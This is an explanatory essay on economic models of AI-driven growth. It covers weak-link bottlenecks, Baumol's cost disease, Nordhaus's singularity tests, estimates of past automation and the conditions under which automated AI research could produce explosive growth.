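The paper is a working draft, and its numbers have changed. The January draft had only the slow case. Version 0.5 followed in May, and slides that Jones presented on 1 May have new figures for both cases. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July blog post that disputes the forecast, gives a σ of 0.2 and the same 2040 growth rate as the slides.

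| Draft | σ | Slow case: income in 2060 above trend | Fast case: growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0.3 (January) | 0.5 | 19% | not included |
| Version 0.4 (March) | 0.3 | 13% | 9.6% |
| Later figures (May to July) | 0.2 | 15% | 13% |

The slow forecast for 2060 hardly depends on σ in this range, although σ greatly affects the one-off ceiling. Jones and Tonetti fit the model to American history, and a model that has to reproduce 2% growth up to 2020 will not predict a very different rate soon afterwards. The long-run forecast changed much more between drafts. In Jones and Tonetti's January draft, growth exploded even in the baseline, where some human work always remains. In the March draft, the slow case of that baseline levels off.

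### How strong the feedback is

One number, Φ, decides between levelling off and exploding in the baseline. Suppose total output grows 1% a year, and research spending with it. The new ideas improve machines and people, and income per person grows as a result. Φ is how much it grows, in per cent. The formula is

Φ = λ/(1 − ϕ) × (θ_people + θ_machines × *s*/(1 − *s*)).

The first part, λ/(1 − ϕ), is how much faster ideas grow when research spending grows 1% faster. Jones and Tonetti set λ = 1 and ϕ = −2, where the negative ϕ means that past discoveries make new ones harder, so this part is one-third. The two θ's are the percentage gains in productivity from 1% more ideas, and *s* is the machines' long-run share of income, 0.36. Dividing *s* by 1 − *s* allows for the fact that extra output buys extra machines, which produce more output still. With θ_people at 0.5 in both cases,

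- slow case: 1/3 × (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57) = 0.95,
- fast case: 1/3 × (0.5 + 9.96 × 0.57) = 2.06.

When Φ is below 1, each round of the loop adds less than the one before, so sustained growth needs a source outside the loop, which in this model is population growth. If Φ is 0.95 and population grows 1% a year, the first round adds 0.95% to income per person, the next adds 0.95 times as much, and so on, for a total of 19% a year. When Φ is above 1, each round adds more than the last, and growth explodes even if population is constant.

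The 19% deserves little weight. At a Φ of 0.90 the same sum gives 9%, at 0.98 it gives 49%, and with no population growth it gives zero. The slow case also sits almost on the line between the two regimes. Φ would reach 1 if the machines' long-run share of income were 38% instead of 36%, and in 2023 it was already 42%. Jones and Tonetti offer a shortcut that shows the role of σ:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people + *x*/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output.

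If people improve 0.5% a year, *x* is 1.7% and total growth is 3%, the result is about 0.98 at σ = 0.3 and 1.3 at σ = 0.5. That is why growth exploded in the January draft. Nobody knows σ between tasks well enough to say whether the economy is above or below 1.

A Φ just above 1 makes little difference for the next few generations, though, because the explosion it produces is extremely slow. Jones and Tonetti approximate the number of years until output becomes infinite as 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate). For the fast case, this gives 23 years, which underestimates the roughly 40 years in the full simulation. With a Φ of 1.02 and initial growth of 2%, it gives 2,500 years.

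### What growth data can and cannot settle

In the slow case, the three endings produce similar growth for about 75 years. Even perfect growth data up to 2090 would not show whether some tasks will always need humans or machines will soon do everything. The summary of the February talk says this long wait may give humanity time to deal with inequality and existential risk from AI. The fast case leaves far less time.

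The fast and slow cases separate almost at once, while the different endings separate later. By 2030 growth is above 6% in the fast case and barely above 2% in the slow one. A few more years of ordinary growth would be evidence against the idea that machines everywhere are already improving the way computers do, but would not help predict what happens to the last 3% of tasks.

The slow case depends on that uncertain estimate of past automation. If the AI tool overstated the pace by a factor of two, the estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. Past growth would then owe much less to machines outpacing people, and there would be little to drive the feedback loop. If the tool instead understated the pace, the acceleration would come sooner.

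Even a perfect estimate of the past would help predict the future only if AI resembles earlier machines, and the critics dispute that assumption.

### The case for a faster pace

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, an essay replying to the January draft, argues that every part of the model would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. It says that decades of older data cannot reflect what has changed in the last three to five years. In research, for example, AI may make it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier work, which would raise ϕ, and to choose better experiments, which would raise λ.

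This is plausible, and a small change in ϕ, from −2 to −1.8, would raise Φ in the slow case from 0.95 to 1.02, just above the threshold of 1 for explosive growth. At that value, output would become infinite only after about 2,500 years. For that to happen within 20 years, starting from 2% growth, Φ would have to be about 3.5, far above even the fast case. A sudden improvement in research would also raise growth immediately, an effect the approximation leaves out, so AI could still matter a great deal over the next decade by this route. But it would have to change research a lot, and the essay's evidence so far consists of anecdotes.

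The essay also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third input that grows with investment in AI. In the equations, a digital worker that can replace a person at a task is equivalent to another machine, so adding digital workers changes the forecast only if they can do tasks that existing machines can't, or if they multiply faster than other machines. The suggestion therefore amounts to a claim about how soon the remaining 19% of tasks will be automated. A separate criticism is that the model doesn't distinguish between types of ideas, so it can't represent AI research speeding up further AI research, a possibility that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues modelled in 2025.

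Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones and Tonetti's reasoning but still expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The disagreement is almost entirely about robots. The post predicts that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and interprets the slow case as implying that this won't happen until the 2040s or later. Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people seem likely to keep for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. Bayesian Investor thinks growth may not require all of these tasks, and expects machines to be better than people by about 2030 at the ones it does require.

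The post argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to learn in ways that transfer from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early for this to show. As evidence, the post cites tests by the research group METR in which AI can complete steadily longer tasks, and it assumes that the trend will carry over to physical work.

According to the growth formula with σ = 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires machines to take over 21% of the remaining tasks every year, about twelve times the historical rate. The human share would fall from 19% to about 2% within a decade. The stock of machines would also have to grow 30% a year. That stock is now worth about two and a half years of output, so at today's prices the economy would have to invest almost 90% of its output. Explosive growth by 2040 therefore requires robots that are cheap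 as well as capable.

Bayesian Investor goes too far in claiming that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. In these models, σ describes how tasks combine, whether people or machines do them. Bayesian Investor also expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and how much it does so depends on how well other inputs can replace energy.

Jones expects a slower pace, mostly because of historical evidence. His slides point out that American growth stayed at about 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet, and that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Self-driving cars finished a desert race organised by the American defence research agency DARPA in 2005, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving. Jones also argues that because tasks are complements, growth accelerates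 only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so many impressive successes may have little visible effect on GDP. He still expects AI to matter much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

The history is good evidence about machines that engineers had to design for one job at a time, but much weaker evidence about a system that can learn most jobs. If every remaining task needs twenty years of work on rare situations, as driving did, the slow case is about right. If learning one physical job makes the next one easier, *x* will rise well above 2% a year, and even the fast case could be too slow. Jones and Tonetti describe their two cases as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture of the two.

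### Whether there is a hardest task

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines become able to perform steadily more complex ones. The outcome in their model depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can be.

Suppose task complexity has no upper limit, and the share of tasks above any given level of complexity halves each time that level doubles. Machines then take over half of the remaining tasks each time the complexity they can handle doubles. They never automate every task, because they always take over a constant fraction of what remains, as in the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones. Suppose instead that the hardest task people do is 1,000 times as complex as what machines can handle today. Machines can then do every task after ten doublings. They improve at the same steady rate in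 both examples, so we can't tell from their progress which one is true.

Korinek and Suh focus mainly on wages. If task complexity has no limit and enough very complex tasks exist, people always have work and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, people compete with machines at every task and wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier, when automation spreads faster than machines are built and too many workers crowd into the remaining tasks.

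The human brain has a finite capacity, which is a good reason to think that the complexity of human work has a limit too. But some tasks are left to humans for reasons other than complexity. For example, a rule that a doctor must sign a prescription would still apply no matter how many times AI capabilities doubled.

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia (2025) treat data as the limit instead. Machines learn tasks from data, so even a simple task can be among the last automated if little data exists for it. Programmers leave a record of nearly everything they do, for example, but hardly anyone records how a nurse calms a frightened patient. More capable machines may not help much with such a task until somebody collects the data. The incentive to collect it grows as the task becomes a bottleneck and its price rises. Bayesian Investor thinks that training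 robots already depends mostly on spending enough on computing and data. If so, a shortage of recordings would delay automation by years rather than generations.

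## What past changes in sector shares show

Forecasts about the last tasks left to humans draw on how machines took over earlier ones, and farming has the longest record. According to the US Department of Agriculture, 41% of American workers farmed in 1900 and about 2% did in 2000. Even so, farm output nearly tripled between 1948 and 2021. The table compares farming with other sectors, using figures from the same department, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services.

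| | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, of all workers | 41% (1900) | 2% (2000) |
| Farming, of GDP | 8% (1930) | 0.7% (2002) |
| Manufacturing, of non-farm jobs | 31% (1950) | 8.5% (2019) |
| Manufacturing, of GDP | 25% (1947) | 11% (2019) |
| Private health care and education, of non-farm jobs | 5% (1950) | 16% (2019) |
| Health spending, of GDP | 5% (1960) | 18% (2019) |

*Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2022) groups all industries with a tangible product (farming, mining, construction, manufacturing and utilities) into one goods sector. That sector's share of American output fell from 45% in 1947 to 20% in 2019, and services now make up the rest.

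Food was once the bottleneck in nearly every economy, because when most people have to farm, few are left to do anything else. Then farming improved faster than other sectors. In the data that Jones and Tonetti use, farm productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew 3.3% a year from 1950 to 2021, against 1.2% for private business as a whole. People eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things, and workers moved into producing those things. A sector's share of the economy can therefore shrink because it has stopped being a bottleneck.

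A sector's share can also fall for less favorable reasons. Manufacturing lost some of its share to imports, and Baumol's stately houses lost theirs because they became too expensive to run. Telling these cases apart requires data on prices and quantities as well as shares.

As productivity growth shrinks a sector's share of output, further productivity growth there also adds less to the growth of the whole economy. When goods were 45% of output, an extra percentage point of productivity growth in goods added 0.45 points to overall growth. At 20%, it adds 0.2 points, and an extra point in farming now adds less than 0.01 points.

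### The shrinking share of computing

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) estimated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014.

Payments to owners of information technology rose from about 3.7% of private-business income to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but have since fallen to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti cite this fall as evidence that σ is below 1.

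The size of the fall is harder to explain. At σ = 0.5, a single halving of computing's relative price would cut its share from 4.3% to about 3.1%, which is almost the whole drop. Ten halvings would have cut it to about 0.14%. The right number of halvings is uncertain, because information technology includes cables, screens and other equipment that got cheaper more slowly than raw computation, but it is surely more than one. Either σ is much closer to 1 than Jones and Tonetti assume (about 0.95, if there were ten halvings), or businesses kept giving computers new tasks, which pushed the share back up. New tasks are probably most of the explanation, given how many things businesses still did on paper in 2000. In that case, the computing share supports both sides of the argument about AI, because more computing for the same tasks soon became almost worthless, but businesses kept finding new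 tasks for it.

By contrast, Nordhaus found that the prices of six groups of information products, including phone service, internet access and video, fell while their share of consumer spending rose in every period he examined. This could mean that σ is above 1, or just that people got richer and wanted more of these products. His statistical tests did not show which.

AI may already be reversing the decline among businesses. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital equipment and buildings in 2025 and were forecast to spend roughly double that in 2026. This investment will raise computing's share of income only if customers pay enough for the results.

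### What the shift to slow sectors has cost

If spending moves toward sectors that improve slowly, average productivity growth falls even if growth doesn't slow within any sector. Nordhaus (2002) separated this loss, which he called the Baumol effect, from the growth an economy would have had with its original mix of industries.

Duernecker and colleagues report that output per unit of labour grew 2.05% a year in goods and 1.24% in services between 1947 and 2019. With the 1947 mix of 45% goods and 55% services, average growth is 0.45 × 2.05 + 0.55 × 1.24 = 1.60% a year. With the 2019 mix of 20% goods and 80% services, it is 0.20 × 2.05 + 0.80 × 1.24 = 1.40%. By this rough calculation, the shift towards services has lowered annual growth by about 0.2 percentage points.

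The full studies do the same with dozens of industries. In *Baumol's Diseases*, which covers 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus confirmed most of Baumol's predictions. He found that stagnant industries had rising prices and falling relative output, and that employment tended to grow more slowly in fast-improving industries, except in manufacturing. Stagnant industries also tended to take a growing share of spending, but that link was only marginally significant. The changing mix of industries lowered growth by between 0.27 and 0.89 percentage points a year, depending on the method.

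Duernecker and colleagues get smaller estimates for 1949 to 2019. They adjusted for workers' education and experience, and their period includes two recent decades in which the effect was weak. They also compared the original sector mix with each year's actual mix, whereas Nordhaus compared it with the final mix, which makes the loss look bigger.

| Average yearly growth, 1949–2019 | Actual | With the original mix | Loss |
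|---|---|---|---|
| Output per unit of labour and capital | 0.57% | 0.81% | 0.24 points |
| Output per unit of labour | 1.51% | 1.67% | 0.16 points |

Without this loss of 0.24 points a year over seventy years, productivity in 2019 would have been 18% higher. The loss peaked at 0.48 points a year in the 1980s and fell to 0.13 in the 2010s, so the Baumol effect has not grown steadily stronger.

These numbers are modest, but the loss grows with the gap in productivity growth between the sectors, and goods improved less than one percentage point a year faster than services. Suppose AI and robots raised productivity growth in goods to 20% a year while services carried on as before. Average growth would be about 5% with goods at 20% of output and about 3.3% once the goods share had fallen to 11%, a loss of 1.7 percentage points a year. A larger gap would probably also make the share fall faster.

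### Which services people switch to

Productivity growth varies widely among service industries. Duernecker and colleagues split them into those with above-average and below-average growth. Output per unit of labour grew 4.5% a year in air transport and 2.1% in retailing, but only 0.65% in education and 0.1% in hospitals and nursing homes. In restaurants it fell by 0.5% a year. Part of that fall may be measurement error. If expensive restaurants replace cheap ones, statisticians count the extra cooks but may not fully account for the improvement in the meals.

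Baumol's worst case requires the services with the slowest productivity growth to dominate the economy. Their share of service output rose until the 1970s and then levelled off, even though their relative price began to climb faster. Duernecker and colleagues' explanation is that people buy more of these slow services as they get richer, but switch to fast-improving ones as the price gap widens. The model that best fits American data has a σ of 0.27 between goods and services, but 1.03 between fast and slow services. Estimates from consumer surveys from 1999 to 2015 also put σ between the two kinds of service above 1.

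The model predicts little further slowdown in productivity growth. If each sector keeps improving as it did between 1999 and 2019, overall productivity growth falls from 0.81% a year in the 2020s and 2030s to 0.74% in the 2070s and 2080s. If the slow services stop improving, it falls from 0.73% to 0.65% over the same period. The declines are small because the economy has already made most of its shift from goods to services, and the mix within services barely changes. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) also expect the American loss to shrink rapidly, but not the European one, because some stagnant services have expanded greatly in Europe.

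A σ above 1 between services would support the case for explosive growth, because stagnation in hospitals could not stop the economy from growing if other services improved fast enough. But 1.03 is barely above 1, and Duernecker and colleagues found that a model with σ at exactly 1 fits the national data almost as well. The data also cover a period when productivity grew only about two percentage points a year faster in the fast services than in the slow ones. At the prices that gap produced, consumers might replace a restaurant meal with a streamed film, but they might not accept any number of films in place of a nurse's care.

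Sectors also move between the two groups. Of the 37 service industries, 15 switched groups between the first and second halves of the period, 11 of them from fast to slow. Because the groups are defined relative to an average, those 11 may still have been improving. Still, the shift is some evidence against the idea that industries only move out of stagnation.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

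Nordhaus also asked whether information technology would soon raise growth sharply. He defined a "singularity" as the moment when growth passes 20% a year, which is less extreme than output becoming infinite at a definite date. In his model, this requires σ above 1 between information capital (such as computers and software) and other inputs. The economy then relies more and more on the input that improves fastest, and uses its output to make more of that input. In one simulation, with σ at 1.25 and technology that makes capital 10% more productive every year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

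The model implies several changes that should be visible beforehand, and Nordhaus looked for six of them in American data. The results in the table are from his 2017 draft. The final version, Nordhaus (2021), appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows three of the six and adds other measures. Its ratings are from 1 July 2026.

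| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Rating in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous, close to 1 | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth speeding up | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | No | Not tracked |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Yes, but more than a century away | Mild for equipment, strong for software and research |
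| Rapid growth that official statistics miss | No | Not tracked |

For the last of these tests, Nordhaus reasoned that if computers were improving much faster than the statistics show, the industries that buy them would appear to have unexplained productivity growth, and they did not. His estimate of "a century away" came from extending trends in a straight line. Capital's share of income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that pace it would reach 80%, the level at which growth takes off in his simulation, around 2100.

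Extrapolating a straight line is an odd way to date the singularity, which is supposed to arrive by acceleration. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the tests use a small amount of fairly short-term data and a very opinionated model of technological change. The objection seems right about the dates. Nordhaus's conclusion that the singularity was not near is more robust, because it depends only on there having been no acceleration up to 2014.

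In the newer ratings, Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive sign of a transformation. It rates two of its twelve measures as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral. The lab fits a trend to each measure up to 2019, then checks whether recent values are unusually high compared with the trend's level in 2010. A share that kept rising at its old pace can therefore earn "strong evidence", and the lab describes both strong ratings as continuations of historical trends. Jones and Tonetti estimate that automation has slowed slightly since 2000, when capital's share began to climb, so faster automation isn't an obvious cause of that rise.

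Productivity is the measure to watch because any route to explosive growth requires it to rise. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported one economist's view that the takeoff had started after productivity growth doubled in 2025. The think tank CSIS is unconvinced, noting in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that output grew about as fast through 2025 as between 2013 and 2019, while growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. Output per hour therefore rose, but it would also have risen if firms were just shedding workers they had kept on through a downturn. In its July rating, the lab found no break in labour productivity.

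### How much past growth came from automation

Industry shares are weak evidence about tasks, so Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much productivity growth in American private business from 1950 to 2023 depended on machines taking over new tasks.

1. Official statistics imply that the human side of production became 2.3% more effective each year.
2. Some of that is crowding, as people concentrate on the tasks that remain. With *x* at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, the formula *x*/(1 − σ) puts crowding at 2.4% a year. That leaves about −0.1% for people getting better at their tasks and for all other improvements.
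3. Total productivity grew 1.2% a year, so better machines must have supplied the rest. Machines earned 35% of income on average, so they must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

A firm automates a task when a machine can do it for about the same cost as a person, so the switch itself brings almost no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and a person mostly doesn't. Jones and Tonetti say that today's graduate would probably not be much better than a graduate of 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer.

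They then suppose that machines took over no new tasks after 1950. Machines keep improving at the same speed, but only at the third of tasks they already did. Their share of income falls to almost nothing by 2023, compared with 42% in reality, so their progress adds less and less to productivity growth. Annual productivity growth falls from 1.2% by at least 1.0 percentage point, or 87%.

The calculation assumes that inventors in this frozen economy would have worked on the same things, which Jones and Tonetti acknowledge may not be true. It also assumes that machines tended to take over the tasks that used the most labour. The result depends even more on σ and on the measured pace of automation:

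| Private business, 1950–2023 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement of people and everything else, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' yearly lead over people, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| Productivity growth lost by freezing automation, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

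A loss of 134% would mean that productivity fell for seventy years and that people, or the way the economy organises them, became almost 1% less effective every year. That is hard to believe, so either σ is below 0.5 or automation was slower than Jones and Tonetti estimated.

The conclusion would be very different if automation were slower. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the loss from freezing when automation runs at half the estimated pace, but with a lead of 0.1 points, their formula would put the loss at no more than a few per cent.

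So the dates matter a great deal. Jones and Tonetti got them from a language model, OpenAI's Deep Research, instead of hiring research assistants. The model listed tasks that each industry needs and that a person could in principle do. For each decade, it then marked each task as automated or not, or gave a percentage if machines did part of it. The automated share, *f*, is a plain average over the list.

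A human historian would have trouble dividing work into tasks too, since tilling a field can count as one task or five, and the choice changes the average. The model also drew up its lists with information about which tasks machines eventually took over. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, which would expose random errors but not a bias that every run shares. For now, it is plausible that most growth came from automating new tasks, but the 87% estimate is far too precise.

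### Two readings of steady growth

American growth stayed near 2% a year as electricity and computers spread, and Jones treats this as evidence that bottlenecks strongly limit growth. The automation estimates partly support this reading, because the spread of computers did not speed up automation across the economy as a whole. Industries that automated faster did not always have rapid productivity growth either. From 1987 to 2017, the software industry automated 3.2% of its remaining tasks each year, almost twice the rate for private business, yet its productivity grew only 1.8% a year.

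However, if Jones and Tonetti are even roughly right, growth would have mostly stopped had businesses automated no new tasks after 1950. Growth continued because businesses kept removing bottlenecks. The steady 2% growth rate then comes from removing them at a steady pace, so someone can accept all the historical data and still expect AI to remove bottlenecks faster.

The steady period also covers only part of history. Income per person hardly grew for centuries before the Industrial Revolution, and Nordhaus accepts that productivity growth has clearly risen since. In the United States, industrialisation began while most people still worked on farms, so a large, slow sector did not prevent growth from accelerating. But the acceleration took generations, and growth levelled off at about 2% a year. This history shows that growth rates can change, but not that they can reach 30%.

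Of the industries Jones and Tonetti studied, computer and electronics manufacturing automated fastest, at an average of 4.2% of its remaining tasks a year. Explosive growth would require five times that rate, or 21% a year, at σ = 0.3.

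## Whether automated research can outrun the bottlenecks

No American industry has come close to automating 21% of its remaining tasks in a year, but none has had millions of extra researchers working on the problem. People who expect explosive growth think AI could supply them. They argue that AI would automate research, starting with AI research, and that this would speed up whatever is still slow, for instance by producing robots that can rewire a house.

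Automated research can outrun the bottlenecks only if research speeds up faster than discoveries get harder to make. Research must also have few bottlenecks of its own, or lose them quickly.

### Harder ideas

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's Law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that keeping this up took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity had fallen sharply in many other industries and products.

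This doesn't rule out a research-driven explosion. Whether one can happen depends on *r*, the number of times a technology doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort (this *r* is unrelated to Baumol's growth rate). Between 1971 and 2014, chip technology doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so *r* for chips is about 5, even though ideas for improving them became much harder to find.

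| Field | *r* | Improvement when research effort doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5 | 32-fold |
| AI software | 1 | 2-fold |
| General technology | 0.3 | 1.23-fold |

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which has the most detailed economic model of the argument, uses roughly these values. General technology means whatever raises productivity across the economy, and doubling it takes about ten times the research effort. Jones and Tonetti's simulations use almost the same value, one-third, but they apply it to a single stock of ideas, so they have no separate loop in which AI improves AI.

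### Feedback within software

That loop could be fastest in software, because a company can deploy a better program the same day, without building anything. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Those researchers then improve the software again, and if *r* is above 1, each round is faster than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this could speed up AI progress dramatically even if chips don't improve.

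Suppose AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips, and twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done in a month. If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and *r* is 1, every later doubling also takes six months. At an *r* of 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so progress slows. At 1.2, each takes 11% less time than the last, and the equations give infinite efficiency after about four and a half years. At 1.9, that happens after 21 months.

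So it matters a good deal whether *r* is 1 or somewhat higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They judge that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start an intelligence explosion, but think the newest systems are probably getting close.

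These equations give the number of AI researchers of a given ability that the chips can run. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) calls growth in this number a labour explosion, and notes that AI companies could also use the extra labour to make AI more intelligent. The equations may therefore understate how fast the loop could go.

### The explosion condition

Davidson and colleagues connect the software loop to the rest of the economy. Better software and chips increase AI labour, the amount of work that AI can do. AI does a fraction *f* of the research in each field. Better general technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more chips and research.

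Growth is explosive if a 1% rise in AI labour leads, through all these routes together, to a further rise of more than 1%. A simplified version of the condition is

*f*_software × *r*_software + *f*_chips × *r*_chips + economic loop > 1.

The economic loop is the percentage by which output grows when AI labour grows by 1%. If AI does a fraction *f* of both general research and ordinary production, and labour earns two-thirds of income, this comes to about 1.45 × *f*. Of this, *f* comes from the extra work in production, and 0.45 × *f* comes from better technology and the additional machines it pays for.

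| Loop | 13% automation everywhere | Software research fully automated, nothing else | Software research fully automated, 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (*r* = 1) | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chips (*r* = 5) | 0.65 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Economy | 0.19 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Total | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.32 |

The simplified total passes 1 at an automated share of 13.4%, close to the 13% that Davidson and colleagues find sufficient. Fully automating software research alone brings the total exactly to the threshold. Adding 5% automation in the other sectors raises it well above the threshold, and in their simulation output becomes infinite within six years. This happens so soon because the simulation starts from recent trends in AI progress, which is far faster than the 2% growth of the wider economy.

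Chips contribute two-thirds of the total in the first column. The low threshold of 13% therefore depends on chip research continuing to produce gains as it did under Moore's Law, and on better designs soon becoming working chips, although chip factories take years to build.

### The human share has to keep shrinking

All of these totals depend heavily on the assumption that σ = 1 between research tasks. At σ = 1, more AI labour on 13% of the tasks can make up for any shortage of people on the other 87%. At σ = 0.3, the ceiling formula implies that even infinitely productive AI on 13% of tasks would raise research output by only 6%, or by 22% if the researchers it replaced all moved to the remaining tasks, and neither gain could produce explosive growth.

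Software research would escape this limit if AI did all of it, because there would be no human tasks left. But the 5% automation elsewhere would soon stop adding anything, and the values in the third column of the table would fall back towards those in the second. Explosive growth would then depend on *r* for software being above 1.

Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth is still possible with σ below 1 if automation keeps spreading fast enough. Each 1% rise in AI labour relative to human labour must cut the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks by (1 − σ)%.

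The rule follows from the balance between machine income and wages in the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones:

(*f*/(1 − *f*))^(1/σ) × (*L*/*K*)^((1 − σ)/σ).

Let *K* be AI labour and *L* human labour. If *K*/*L* rises by 1%, the second factor falls by (1 − σ)/σ%. To cancel that, *f*/(1 − *f*) has to rise by (1 − σ)%, so its inverse, the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks, has to fall by the same percentage. AI then keeps a constant share of the value of research. That share replaces *f* in the explosion condition, which uses *f* itself when σ is 1.

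If AI labour doubles every year relative to human labour and σ is 0.3, the ratio must fall by 38% a year, to 2^(−0.7), or 62%, of its previous value. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American business has automated about 2% of its remaining tasks a year, and that the ratio fell by about 3% a year, from about 2.0 in 1950 to 0.23 in 2023. The table starts from research in which AI does half the tasks.

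| Years from start | Automated share needed | Automated share at the historical pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 51% |
| 5 | 92% | 54% |
| 10 | 99.2% | 57% |

The required pace is about 13 times the historical one. This is a rough comparison, because the requirement applies to research while the historical record covers all private business and comes from a language model's estimates. The requirement also gets harder to meet as the explosion proceeds. If AI labour grew tenfold a year instead of doubling, the ratio would have to fall 80% a year.

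There are good reasons to expect AI to beat the historical pace in research. Unlike most past machines, a single AI model can learn many tasks. AI research also happens almost entirely on computers, and its results are often easy to measure. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that AI did 1% of the company's research and development work in March 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, and 26% by August. If shares of work correspond to shares of tasks, the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks fell from 99 to just under 3 in five months, far faster than 38% a year.

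But the first quarter of the work is presumably the easiest, and the condition applies all the way to the last few per cent. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days, and that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate. They cite the model by Davidson and colleagues as indirect evidence that such tasks need not prevent an explosion. Two of that model's four authors, Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek, also helped write the Chan paper, so the model isn't independent support.

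Computing power could stay scarce as well as people, because AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on the same chips that run the researchers. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. This constraint mostly disappears if small experiments predict the results of large ones well enough. Chan and colleagues think the evidence cannot yet settle this.

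### How much faster a laboratory could go

The explosion condition treats each field of research as a single unit, but there are also bottlenecks within a laboratory. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) asks how much faster a research team with a fixed budget would make progress if machines became vastly better. (Benjamin Jones is the co-author of Jones and Liu. Charles Jones wrote the simulations with Tonetti.) Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, and Benjamin Jones treats the remaining third as spending on machines.

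If machines became infinitely productive at everything they already do in research, and σ were 0.5, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. The earlier formula gives the same result for a third of the economy when everyone moves to the remaining tasks, because a research team spends the money it saves on its bottlenecks. But AI can't replace a telescope or a centrifuge, and if only half of the machine tasks became infinitely productive, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

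Much larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. The table shows the maximum speed of progress, as a multiple of today's, if machines were infinitely good at every task they do. The last column uses Benjamin Jones's formula with the value of σ that Jones and Tonetti prefer.

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.7 |
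| 50% | 9 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 225 | 48 |

At σ = 0.5, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about half of human researchers' tasks, however capable it is. At σ = 0.3, it requires about 70%. Beyond that threshold, the productivity AI needs falls quickly as it takes over more tasks. At σ = 0.5, for example, AI that takes over 60% of the tasks must be about 100 times as productive as today's machines to achieve the tenfold speed-up, but if it takes over 80%, ten times as productive is enough.

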